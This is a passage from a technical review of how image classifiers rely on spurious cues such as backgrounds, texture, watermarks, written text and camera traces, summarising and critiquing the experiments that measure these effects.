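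This probably understates the role of the background. Suppose a model distinguishes polar bears from brown bears partly by the snow. It might classify a polar bear on grass as a brown bear, even though the score for "brown bear" depends mostly on the animal. The method would then count the error as a confusion between similar animals, although the missing snow caused it.

Removing the background is a more direct test. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) used a segmentation model to cut out each object and classified the objects separately. Accuracy rose on CounterAnimal and four other datasets, which suggests that backgrounds had caused some of the errors. But one of the paper's methods for selecting the right object uses the true label, which gives the classifier extra help. Higher accuracy also doesn't explain the gap between easy and hard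 photographs unless removing the background helps the hard ones more.

Agarwal and colleagues built a dataset by using an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 scenes, such as a beach or a kitchen. CLIP's accuracy was an average of 23.8 points lower on these images than on unedited photographs. It hardly changed for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for others. These figures include any accuracy lost because of the editing itself.

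### The hardest pairing of objects and backgrounds

*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Li, 2026) deals with two of these problems, the use of the tested models to select backgrounds and the effect of editing. Li split 40 ImageNet classifiers, with ImageNet accuracies from 63% to 89%, into two halves of similar strength, then used one half to determine which backgrounds were hard and tested the other.

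The images came from COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with outlined objects. Li took 100 cut-outs of each of eight objects and 100 crops of each of eight backgrounds, and pasted every cut-out onto one crop of each background. This gave 6,400 pictures, or 100 for each of the 64 combinations of object and background. All the objects were centred and about the same size. An answer counted as correct if the classifier gave the right object more probability than the other seven.

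A pairing assigns a different background to each object, for example sea to trucks and sky to dogs. There are 8! = 40,320 possible pairings, and Li chose the one on which the first half of the classifiers did worst. Li then used the second half to compare this pairing with 200 random ones. Every pairing uses the same cut-outs and crops, so only the combinations differ.

To check for effects of pasting, Li also pasted each object back onto its own scene, with the same blending and one extra resizing of the scene. The main results exclude any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800 in this check.

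On the photographs Li used to choose the pairing, average accuracy fell from 49.8% on random pairings to 42.4% on the hardest one. But the hardest of 40,320 pairings tends to look harder than it is, because its low accuracy is partly due to chance features of those photographs. After a correction for this, the lower bound on the drop was only 1.3 points, below the 3 points Li had set as the minimum that would count.

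Li therefore tested the same pairing on 1,600 new photographs. Fourteen of the 20 held-out classifiers passed the pasting check on these, and their average accuracy fell from 50.3% to 43.7%, a drop of 6.6 points with a lower bound of 4.2. The drop was about the same across all 20 classifiers, and it was 7.1 points on a third set of photographs. Neither blurring the edges of the cut-outs nor trimming them by a pixel made much difference.

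Most of the drop came from two combinations, airplane on building and truck on sea. The last column below gives the share of COCO photographs of each object that also contain the background.

| Object | Background in the hardest pairing | Drop on new photographs (points) | Share of COCO photographs with this background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | Building | 22.9 | 37% |
| Truck | Sea | 13.9 | 2% |
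| Bus | Concrete wall | 6.9 | 19% |
| Cat | Grass | 6.4 | 5% |
| Horse | Snow | 2.6 | 3% |
| Dog | Sky | 1.3 | 18% |
| Train | Tree | 0.2 | 60% |
| Car | Clouds | −1.8 | 16% |

Airplanes and trucks account for about 70% of the total. When Li excluded both objects and their two backgrounds, the other six combinations lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, with a lower bound of 0.6. So there is good evidence that some combinations are hard for many classifiers, but much less evidence that the effect extends to most objects.

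The hard combinations are not simply the rare ones. Buildings appear in more than a third of COCO's airplane photographs, and horses on snow are rare but caused only a small drop. (COCO is not what these classifiers trained on, so its frequencies are only a rough guide.)

Li's tests on plain grey make it seem more likely that buildings and grass interfere with recognising an airplane than that the classifiers need the sky. Compared with the same airplanes on grey, the first half of the classifiers lost 51 points on buildings and 44 on grass, but only 4 or 5 on clouds and sky. If they needed the sky, they should have done badly on grey too. Buildings and grass might suggest one of the other objects, or their clutter might make the outline harder to see, but Li's results don't show which.

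Weaker classifiers generally lost more accuracy. On the new photographs, the held-out classifiers that had trained only on standard ImageNet lost 7.2 points, compared with 4.6 for the five that had trained on more data. The hardest pairing did not reliably reverse the order of any two classifiers, so it mainly shows how much accuracy each one loses.

### Diffusion models as classifiers

Reliance on backgrounds also depends on how a model classifies images. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step, guided by a caption, but it can also classify them. The user adds different levels of noise to a photograph and, at each level, runs the model with every candidate caption. The answer is the caption that gives the lowest average error in predicting the added noise.

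Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, compared Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP, a CLIP model that uses the same text encoder. They tested both on photographs from 20 ImageNet classes, with the original background and with several replacements.

| Background | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Regenerated from the class name | 97.0% | 99.6% |
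| Regenerated from an automatic caption | 85.0% | 94.5% |
| Conflicting colour | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Conflicting texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| Removed | 81.3% | 97.1% |

The diffusion classifier lost about 15 points of accuracy with conflicting colours and 19 with conflicting textures, while OpenCLIP lost 5.5 and 7.4. (The paper's summary gives about 2 for OpenCLIP, which does not match its own accuracies.) However, OpenCLIP started with far fewer errors, and conflicting textures multiplied them by four, compared with about three for the diffusion classifier. The last row is clearer evidence of a difference, because removing the background lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy by 10 points and OpenCLIP's by less than half a point.

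Fathi and colleagues attribute the reliance on the background to the scoring rule, which adds up the error over the whole image, so a large background can outweigh the object. They found more error on the background than on the object at every noise level, and conflicting backgrounds made the imbalance worse. However, error that is the same for every caption cancels out when the captions are compared, so a large background error did not necessarily determine the answer.

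The accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different architecture, also fell with conflicting textures, from 42.1% to 26.7%. This is weaker evidence because its accuracy was already low on the original photographs.

### When context is legitimate evidence

If a model's accuracy drops on unusual backgrounds, even after controlling for the effects of pasting objects onto them, the background affects its answers. Whether this is a fault depends on how clearly the object is visible and where people will use the model.

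In a collection where waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, but water is 19 times as common behind waterbirds, a water background favours a waterbird by 19 to 1. If a bird on water is blurred and its appearance alone favours a landbird by 3 to 1, the combined odds are 19 to 3 for a waterbird. Assuming the blur does not depend on the background, that answer is right 86% of the time. If the bird is clear and its appearance favours a landbird by 1,000 to 1, the combined odds are about 53 to 1 for a landbird, despite the water.

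A classifier that uses the background correctly will change its answer with the background when the object is hard to see, but rarely when the object is clear. Shuffling the backgrounds then makes "waterbird" the wrong answer for the blurred bird three times out of four. Even an ideal classifier for the original collection would therefore have some background gap on a test like ImageNet-9, and the gap suggests a fault only if it is larger than the unclear images can explain.

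Xiao and colleagues similarly note that people also use context, and may need it when an object is blurred or distorted. But most ImageNet objects are easy for people to recognise, so they conclude that the models rely on backgrounds more than people do. Li's airplane results are stronger evidence of a fault. The airplanes are large and centred, and the classifiers named many more of them correctly on a grey background than on buildings, so the cut-outs contained enough information to identify them.

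Responses of the same size to a new background can also reflect different behaviour. In *DECAF*, Lei You (2026) gradually revealed pairs of images showing the same object on different backgrounds, and tracked the difference between a model's scores for the two. The difference either kept the same direction throughout, reversed, or was large for partly revealed images and vanished once both were complete. The study tested 72 models on ImageNet-9 and compared cases with almost the same average difference. The size of that average alone identified the correct pattern 35% of the time, about as often as guessing among the three would. Adding the direction and the final difference raised this to 96%.

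Training a model to ignore backgrounds can make it less accurate on ordinary photographs. Xiao and colleagues used one of several methods for this, training a network on images with random backgrounds. Compared with ordinary training, this raised accuracy on random backgrounds by 17.3 points but lowered it on the original photographs, where the background was still informative.

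## Reliance on texture, shape and colour

A classifier can also recognise an object by its surface. An elephant's wrinkled grey skin is a core feature rather than a spurious cue because it is part of the animal, unlike the water around a duck. But a classifier that depends on it will fail on a line drawing or a bronze statue of an elephant. A 2018 experiment appeared to show that networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by texture, while people rely on shape. The claim became very influential, but more recent work has found problems with how the experiment measured texture and shape, and some other tests give different results.

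### Cue-conflict images

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made images in which shape and texture indicate different objects. They started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background (ten for each of 16 categories, such as cat, clock and truck) and 48 pictures of textures (three per category). All four networks in the study classified all these pictures correctly.

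A style-transfer algorithm then combined an object with a texture. It adjusts an image's pixels until a network's internal features have the same layout as those of the object photograph and the same overall statistics, ignoring position, as those of the texture picture. One result was a cat with elephant skin. A standard ResNet-50 classified the original photograph as "tabby cat" with 71% probability and the combined image as "Indian elephant" with 64%.

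Five images for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category make 1,280. In 80 of these both categories are the same, which leaves 1,200 real conflicts. If n_s answers name the shape and n_t name the texture, then

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t).

Shape bias excludes answers that name neither the shape nor the texture. Ten people, who saw each image for a fraction of a second, had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four convolutional networks, which scan the image with small filters, scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16).

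Geirhos and colleagues suspected that local detail is enough to classify ImageNet photographs. A network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right class among its top five predictions for 70% of them. The researchers therefore made Stylized-ImageNet, in which every photograph has the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicts the class. The patch network's top-five accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet was only 10%. A ResNet-50 trained on the stylised images had a shape bias of 81%.

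| ResNet-50 trained on | ImageNet accuracy | Object detection score | Error on corrupted images (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylised images | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The paper attributes the improvements to a more shape-based representation. That explanation is doubtful because the network trained only on stylised images (second row) showed no improvement in detection or in average error on corrupted images. The gains appeared when training combined both datasets, so the greater variety of images may explain them.

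### Augmentation and the training objective

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained networks on images whose shape and texture conflicted. The networks learned to classify the images by shape at least as easily as by texture, so the convolutional architecture does not prevent a network from using shape.

Augmentation, the random alteration of training images, had the largest effect. Standard ImageNet training uses random crops that can be as small as 8% of the picture. These crops often cut off the object's outline but keep its texture. Training on central crops instead raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Distorting the colours, blurring and adding noise also raised it, and the effects added up. The first four rows below are cumulative. The last four come from a separate comparison of training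 objectives, which used linear probes.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Named the shape | Named the texture | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels, standard crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% |
| With colour distortion, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% |
| With crops of at least 64% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% |
| With stronger augmentation and longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% |
| Class labels | 13.5% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
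| Predicting how far an image is rotated | 14.2% | 29.8% | 32.3% |
| SimCLR (self-supervised) | 17.3% | 29.4% | 37.0% |
| Class labels with SimCLR's augmentation | 23.1% | 34.0% | 40.4% |

SimCLR produced a higher shape bias than ordinary training with labels. But training with labels and the same augmentation produced an even higher one, so most of the difference probably came from the augmentation. In the most shape-biased network, ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

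An encoder with a low shape bias can also still represent shape. Hermann and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the last convolutional layer of a frozen ResNet-50 and recovered the shape of 66% of the conflict images and the texture of 81%, compared with 6% for guessing. This resembles the Waterbirds network that had learned the bird's features but gave more weight to the water in its predictions.

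### Problems with the score

The rotation network in the table shows a weakness of the formula. Its shape bias is 10 points higher than that of the network trained with labels, yet it named the shape only 0.7 points more often. Almost all of the increase came from recognising fewer textures. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model that names 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape bias as one that names 80% and 20%. When they stored the weights of ResNets at lower and lower precision, the networks got worse at recognising both cues, but their shape bias went up.

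Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the images and the procedure.

Their first objection is that the texture cue also contains colour and pieces of outline. The "texture" of a man-made object was also often a photograph of many copies of it, such as rows of bottles, so a network that outputs "bottle" may have recognised the shape of a small bottle.

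Second, style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, while the shape occupies only part of it, so a network that adds up local evidence across the image receives more evidence for the texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested this by masking the texture outside the object. The object's outline and its own texture stayed the same, so a measure of how well a model handles shape should hardly change. Across 86 models, shape-bias scores (corrected for accuracy) rose consistently and substantially. For ordinary networks, the rise was about as large as the gain from training on stylised images. The original score therefore confounds the choice between shape and texture with the amount of texture in the background.

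The third objection is that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the objects' silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. In a control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, people still favoured shape when told to choose the texture, but they used the same icons, so the control doesn't answer the objection.

The images are also hard to read. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in an existing cue-conflict set and in a new one they made. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement on the existing set was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could answer with any of the 1,000 classes, they named the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21%. When answers were restricted to the test's own categories, as in the shape-bias score, the figures were 20%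 and 30%. About half of the answers therefore matched neither the shape nor the texture, and the score leaves these out.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict with suppression: weaken one cue and see how much accuracy remains. They used four alterations:

- for global shape, cutting the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the squares
- for local shape, doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid
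- for texture, a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges
- for colour, converting the image to grey

They applied these to 800 photographs from the same 16 categories, mostly those that a pre-trained ResNet-50 classified most confidently. Twenty people also took the test, this time choosing from written category names. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

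| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost far more from the fine shuffle than from the smoothing, and the paper concludes from this that these networks rely on local shape and not on texture. Modern training, with longer schedules and stronger augmentation, raised the 28% to 62% without changing the architecture. EfficientNet, another convolutional network with a modern training recipe, kept only 24%, so such training does not always help this much. CLIP came closest to people in both shape tests and the texture test.

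However, the alterations differ in strength. By the paper's measures, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the fine texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the edge structure. Comparing 80% with 28% therefore means comparing the loss of about half of one cue with the loss of about four fifths of another. The filter also damages some of the edge structure, and it can remove pixel-level traces of compression unrelated to the object's surface.

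Shuffling also adds borders between the squares. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew the borders from a shuffled image onto the intact one. With an 8 × 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54% with the borders alone and 7% with the full shuffle. The borders lowered the score a lot, but the rearrangement lowered it more. With a 4 × 4 grid, the ResNet-50 with modern training scored almost as well on the full shuffle (84%) as with the borders alone (87%). Some modern augmentation erases or replaces rectangles in the training images, which may make shuffled squares less disruptive for reasons unrelated to shape.

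The choice of photographs matters too. On the full set of ImageNet classes, the standard network kept an average of 62% without texture and 24% without local shape. It still lost more from the shuffle in 88% of classes, but a loss of 38% from smoothing is not small. (Telling apart 1,000 classes, many of them similar animals, probably requires more surface detail than telling apart 16.)

A different pair of alterations reverses the order. Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, removed texture with a long diffusion process that spreads colour along edges but not across them. They removed shape by dividing each picture into 32 irregular cells and filling each cell with a randomly chosen part of the same picture. A ResNet-101, a deeper version of the ResNet-50, got 33% right without texture and 85% without shape, compared with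 99% on the originals.

A ResNet kept most of its accuracy with the 32 cells but only about a quarter with the 36 squares of a 6 × 6 grid, although the number of pieces is similar. One possible reason is that the irregular cells vary in size, so the larger ones can still show a recognisable part of the object. Burgert's rule of accepting only answers with a probability above 50% explains little of the gap, because accepting the most probable category instead raised the result only from 28% to 36%.

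Heinert and colleagues turned the two accuracies into a shape-bias score that ranked 43 models much as the cue-conflict score does (rank correlation 0.905). This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because they compared several ways of removing shape and the one they adopted agreed best with the cue-conflict score. Another, shuffling a regular grid, gave a correlation of only 0.27.

### Tests of shape alone

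Both kinds of test compare shape with texture. Doshi and colleagues instead measured whether a model can use the arrangement of parts at all. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A model scores only if it recognises both pictures in a pair. With nine animals to choose from, guessing would succeed about 1% of the time.

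A ResNet-50 recognised both animals in 17% of pairs, and the patch-based networks did so in 1% to 6%. A vision transformer trained with labels scored 24%. SigLIP, a caption-based model with the same size and similar ImageNet accuracy, scored 78%, and a DINOv2 model scored 61%. When the researchers prevented distant parts of the image from exchanging information in DINOv2's middle layers, its score dropped sharply, which suggests that the model used the overall arrangement.

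Training on stylised images raised the shape bias a lot but barely changed the anagram score. The anagram score also predicted models' reliance on the foreground in ImageNet-9 better than shape bias did (correlations of 0.76 and 0.32). However, the anagrams look like paintings, so a network trained mostly on photographs may fail on them because of their style, while models trained on varied web images have an advantage that has little to do with shape.

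Kim and colleagues also separated the cues, using 6,000 images from ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise by texture, such as strawberries. They removed the other cue from each image and measured how high the correct class ranked among all 1,000 classes. A standard ResNet-50 was nearly balanced, with a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. DINOv2 and OpenCLIP encoders with linear probes preferred shape. The balance on this set may not hold for a cat or a truck, where both cues are available, because the categories were chosen to have one clearly recognisable cue.

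### Photographs, medical images and satellite images

Which cue matters most also depends on the images. Burgert and colleagues repeated the suppression test with ResNet-50s on five datasets from each of three fields.

For ordinary photographs, shuffling reduced accuracy the most, while smoothing the images or removing their colour had little effect on networks that started from ImageNet weights. When the researchers suppressed two cues at once, accuracy was highest with only shape left, lower with only texture, and close to chance with only colour.

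Results for medical images varied more. Removing colour hurt the performance of most models, except those for chest X-rays, which are already grey. Smoothing mattered for tissue slides and blood cells but made little difference for images of the retina or skin. Models for satellite and aerial images depended most on texture, but also on colour. The reliance on texture makes sense for classes such as farmland or residential areas, which have a typical pattern but no typical outline.

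These results make it hard to argue that models should avoid using texture. However, pre-training can change how much models rely on each cue. Starting the satellite models from ImageNet weights made them up to 20% less sensitive to the loss of texture or colour and slightly more sensitive to the loss of shape.

### Preference and reliance

A network can favour texture when texture and shape conflict, yet still recognise objects without it. Suppose that an elephant's texture adds 3 to the score for "elephant", its shape adds 2, and any total above 1 is enough to beat the other classes. The network then still recognises the elephant if either cue is removed. If an image shows a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" scores 3 and "cat" scores 2, so the network chooses "elephant". If it scores every such conflict this way, its shape bias is 0%.

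The results of Geirhos and Burgert can therefore both be right about the same ResNet-50. The conflict score is relevant if a model will be shown objects with misleading surfaces, such as a car with a zebra-stripe wrap, while suppression is relevant if surface detail will be missing, as in blurred or heavily compressed pictures. Neither gives a single number for how much a model relies on texture, because the conflict score depends on where the texture is and the suppression result depends on how thoroughly the alteration removes it.

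The original claim holds in a narrow form. Convolutional networks with standard ImageNet training usually follow texture when it conflicts with shape, at least when the texture covers the whole picture. Augmentation alone can reverse this preference, so it isn't a fixed property of such networks. There is better evidence that they depend on local detail and make little use of the overall arrangement of parts. The results with 9 × 9 patches, the fine shuffle and the anagrams all support this. Whether to call that detail texture or local shape is partly a matter of definition, as with the rows of bottles.

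There is little evidence that newer encoders such as CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 have a general texture bias. They can still rely on texture in a particular task, especially when texture distinguishes the classes, as in satellite images.

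## Watermarks, written text and camera traces

Texture is at least part of the object, but other cues come from how people made, stored and collected the photographs. A seller may put a watermark on every product picture, and cameras and compression software leave invisible patterns in the pixels.

### The carton watermark

ImageNet has a class called "carton", for cardboard boxes. Many of the training photographs in this class have a watermark across the middle that gives, in Chinese characters, the name of a carton factory or a person to contact there. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that a ResNet-50 focuses on this watermark when it predicts "carton". None of the carton photographs in the validation set has the watermark, and the network gets only 48% of them right, compared with 76% across all classes.

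To measure the effect, they put a transparent Chinese watermark on every validation image and compared each model's accuracy with and without it. Their watermark repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut", which differs from the text in the training watermarks, so a model that responds to it is detecting the presence of such writing rather than its content. The table shows some of the models. MAE is a self-supervised method that trains a model to fill in hidden parts of an image.

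| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with watermark | Change on cartons (points) | Change in average probability of "carton", all images (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 76.1% | 49.4% | +40 | +7.56 |
| ViT-L/16, ImageNet labels | 79.6% | 73.4% | +34 | +0.82 |
| ViT-H/14, MAE, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | 86.9% | 83.4% | +30 | +0.43 |
| ViT-L/14, CLIP, OpenAI data | 76.5% | 72.1% | +12 | +0.01 |
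| ViT-L/14, CLIP, LAION-400M data | 72.7% | 67.8% | +12 | +0.03 |

Accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points across all the models in the study. The carton shortcut accounts for only part of that drop, because a watermark also covers part of the object. Even for the ResNet-50, the average probability of "carton" rose by only 7.6 points while accuracy fell by 26.7 points, so most of the new errors were probably predictions of other classes.

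The gain on cartons is better evidence. Writing across a box should make it harder to recognise, yet the ResNet-50 recognised far more cartons with writing across them. But ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, so CLIP's gain of 12 percentage points is six photographs. The average probability OpenAI's CLIP gave to "carton" on the carton photographs rose by less than 2 points, compared with 14 for the version trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION too, which would explain the larger rise.

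Watermarks affect classes other than cartons. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) inserted random strings of seven characters into 998 ImageNet photographs and tested 20 pre-trained networks. They used four kinds of writing: Chinese, Latin, Hindi and digits. For each of the 1,000 class scores, they calculated how often a randomly chosen watermarked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A result of 0.5 means the score does not separate the two sets at all, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

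Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits mainly raised the scores of classes that contain text, such as "web site" and "book jacket". Chinese characters had a stronger effect. They raised the scores of classes with no obvious connection to writing, such as "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", and reliably lowered the scores of some others. In GoogLeNet, 285 of the 1,000 class scores were sensitive to Chinese characters. A class's score can rise consistently without becoming the highest, so adding a watermark doesn't necessarily make the network predict that class.

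Bykov and colleagues reduced this sensitivity by leaving out a small part of a DenseNet-161's representation. They ranked the numbers in the representation by their response to Chinese characters, then trained a new last layer for another photograph dataset without the most responsive ones. Leaving out 0.5% of the numbers, about 11, greatly reduced the new classifier's dependence on the watermark. They could leave out up to 10% with no significant loss of accuracy.

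### Why CLIP reads

ImageNet networks respond to the look of written characters, but CLIP models also respond to what the words mean. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes the original demonstration of a typographic attack, in which Goh and colleagues (2021) attached a handwritten label to an object and CLIP classified the object as whatever the label named.

Caption matching rewards a model for recognising written text, because captions on the web often repeat words visible in the picture, such as the title on a book cover or the brand on a package. If a training batch contains fifty book covers, the title is the easiest way to tell which caption goes with which cover. Written text is therefore a core feature for much of CLIP's training, and becomes a spurious cue only when someone uses the model to name the object the text appears on.

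Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *SCAM* with 1,162 photographs of objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated word handwritten on it. They made a clean copy of each photograph by painting over the word in the colour of the note. The model had to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note, so guessing would give 50%. Across 99 image-text models, accuracy was 26 percentage points lower with the word than without it. The accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 fell from 99.1% to 40.1%, so it chose the word on the note more often than the name of the object. A SigLIP model fell from 99.2% to 81.4%.

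The training data made a large difference. Seven of the models had the same architecture (ViT-B/16) and were trained on differently filtered versions of one web collection. Three of the filters kept image-caption pairs that an existing CLIP model rated as a good match, and the resulting models scored 71% to 80% on the photographs with notes. The other four filters used no such ratings, and their models scored 89% to 92%. A CLIP model that can read will give high ratings to pictures whose text repeats the caption, so filtering with it probably keeps more of these pictures. But better filtering also produces more capable models, and a note can mislead only a model that can read.

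The representation still contains information about the object despite the note. LLaVA is a family of chat models that pass the output of a CLIP encoder to a language model. On the photographs with notes, the encoder alone scored 33.9%. With the same encoder, LLaVA scored 58.4% when its language model had 7 billion weights and 84.9% when it had 34 billion. The larger language model could evidently identify the object from the encoder's output.

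Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, provide a newer measurement. Five CLIP models trained on two billion LAION pairs averaged 81.5% on ordinary photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, and between 45.6% and 57.7% on four sets of images with misleading text. (The sets contain different objects, so not all of the difference is due to the text.)

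Liu and colleagues also looked for the parts of the network that respond to text. A vision transformer has many attention heads, each of which collects information from some patches of the image and adds it to a summary of the whole. In the last fifth of the layers, some heads responded mainly to patches with text, and the images that activated them had little in common except writing. When the researchers stopped these heads from passing on information from the patches, accuracy rose from 45.6% to 82.4% on the hardest set and to between 70% and 75% on the other three, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by one point. *Dyslexify* (2025) had already located such heads in the second half of CLIP's layers and improved accuracy by up to 22 points by switching them off.

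These interventions are good evidence that the heads carry information about the text, since removing their contribution lets the model recognise the object again. The loss of accuracy may exceed one point in other uses, because naming the objects in ImageNet photographs rarely requires reading. Liu and colleagues therefore also tried switching off a head only when its output was stronger than usual for an image without text. This reduced the loss on ordinary photographs to about 0.2 points and kept most of the gain.

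### Traces that people cannot see

A photograph also carries traces of the camera and of later processing. Cameras differ in their lenses and sensors. JPEG compression discards fine detail and often stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness, while resizing and sharpening change how neighbouring pixels relate. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) tested whether 47 frozen encoders keep such information.

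To test for traces of image processing, they processed ImageNet photographs with randomly chosen settings and trained a linear classifier to predict the setting from each model's representation. With some caption-trained models, the classifier was more than 80% accurate for JPEG compression, sharpening and the amount of resizing, where guessing would give 17%, 33% and 33%. Self-supervised encoders generally retained the least information about processing.

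Camera traces are harder to test for, because people photograph different things with different cameras. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr, covered 95% of each image from the centre outwards, and made sure that no photographer appeared in both training and test data. The remaining border was still enough to predict the camera's manufacturer with more than 20% accuracy using every caption-trained encoder, and more than 30% using some, compared with 11% for guessing at random among the nine manufacturers.

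The researchers tested whether this information affects recognition. They classified each test image by the labels of its most similar training images, and changed only how they had processed the training images. In one condition, training images of the correct class had the same compression as the test image, and all other classes had a different one. In the other, the wrong classes shared the test image's compression. Accuracy differed considerably between the two conditions for some models, most of all the caption-trained ones.

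Both conditions are artificial because they require a different training set for every test image. When the researchers assigned the settings at random, accuracy was usually only slightly lower than with uniform processing. The traces therefore matter mainly when they correlate with the classes.

The camera can have a similar effect. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, a model had to find the other photograph of the same subject among the rest. One model was almost perfect when the wrong answers came from a different type of camera than the query, but scored below 85% when they came from the same type. Both photographs in a pair show the same scene from the same angle, so differences in subject matter cannot explain this result.

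### How training data creates the sensitivity

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, argue that encoders learn these traces because they correlate with the content of the training images. They use three kinds of measurement:

- how accurately a linear classifier predicts the processing or camera setting from the representation
- how accurately the representation identifies the object when nobody has manipulated the traces
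- how much the traces distract from the object

Distraction by processing is the gap in accuracy between the two conditions that Ramos and colleagues used, and distraction by the camera is the corresponding gap for the paired photographs.

JPEG settings correlate weakly with class labels in ordinary data. Cramér's V, which measures the association between two sets of categories from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), is 0.047 in the common version of ImageNet and 0.067 in the larger version with about 21,000 classes. Models trained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive to the traces, but the two versions differ in many other ways.

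In a controlled test, Stojnić and colleagues recompressed ImageNet with 22 settings (11 quality levels, each with two ways of storing colour) and assigned one setting to each class at random. Each image received its class's setting with probability p, and otherwise a random one. At p = 100%, the setting alone narrows the possible classes from 1,000 to about 45. The setting is still useful evidence at p = 20%, because about 24% of images in a class (0.2 + 0.8/22) have the setting assigned to that class, compared with 3.6% of images in classes assigned a different setting.

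They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch at several values of p. As p rose, the JPEG setting became easier to predict from the representation, and compression distracted more from the object. Strong correlations lowered accuracy on the original validation images but raised it on validation images recompressed with the same pattern as the training set. At p = 100%, the representations of two example classes were almost completely mixed, and they grouped by compression instead of by class. Experiments with resizing in place of compression, and with two vision transformers, gave similar results.

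The networks also became more sensitive to traces that the researchers had not linked to the classes, including resizing and the camera's manufacturer. Measurements of their layers suggest that these networks learned to preserve fine pixel detail in general. Every version picked up compression in its early layers. With ordinary training, this information faded in the deeper layers, but when compression was strongly correlated with the classes, the information kept growing, and information about resizing persisted too.

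At p = 0, accuracy in predicting the JPEG setting was close to chance and lower than after training on the original ImageNet. Stojnić and colleagues take this as confirmation that the original data contains a correlation. But random recompression is also a form of augmentation, since it shows the network each class at many quality levels and so teaches it to ignore compression. As p rises, this variety shrinks while the correlation grows, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

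Another of their results fits this alternative. They trained a network on Stable Diffusion images, all compressed with the same settings, and it was about as sensitive as one trained on real ImageNet photographs. They suggest that the generator had copied traces from its own training data. Alternatively, the network may never have learned to ignore other compression settings because it saw only one. But missing variety alone would not make a network more accurate when the test images follow the training pattern, so the correlation must also have an effect.

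The caption analysis covered about 40 million LAION images that still had their camera data, with the captions sorted into 6,238 topics. Camera settings varied by topic. Football pictures, for example, tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and bird pictures differ from kitchen pictures in exposure time. Some of these correlations would persist in any collection, because photographers have practical reasons to use a long lens for football.

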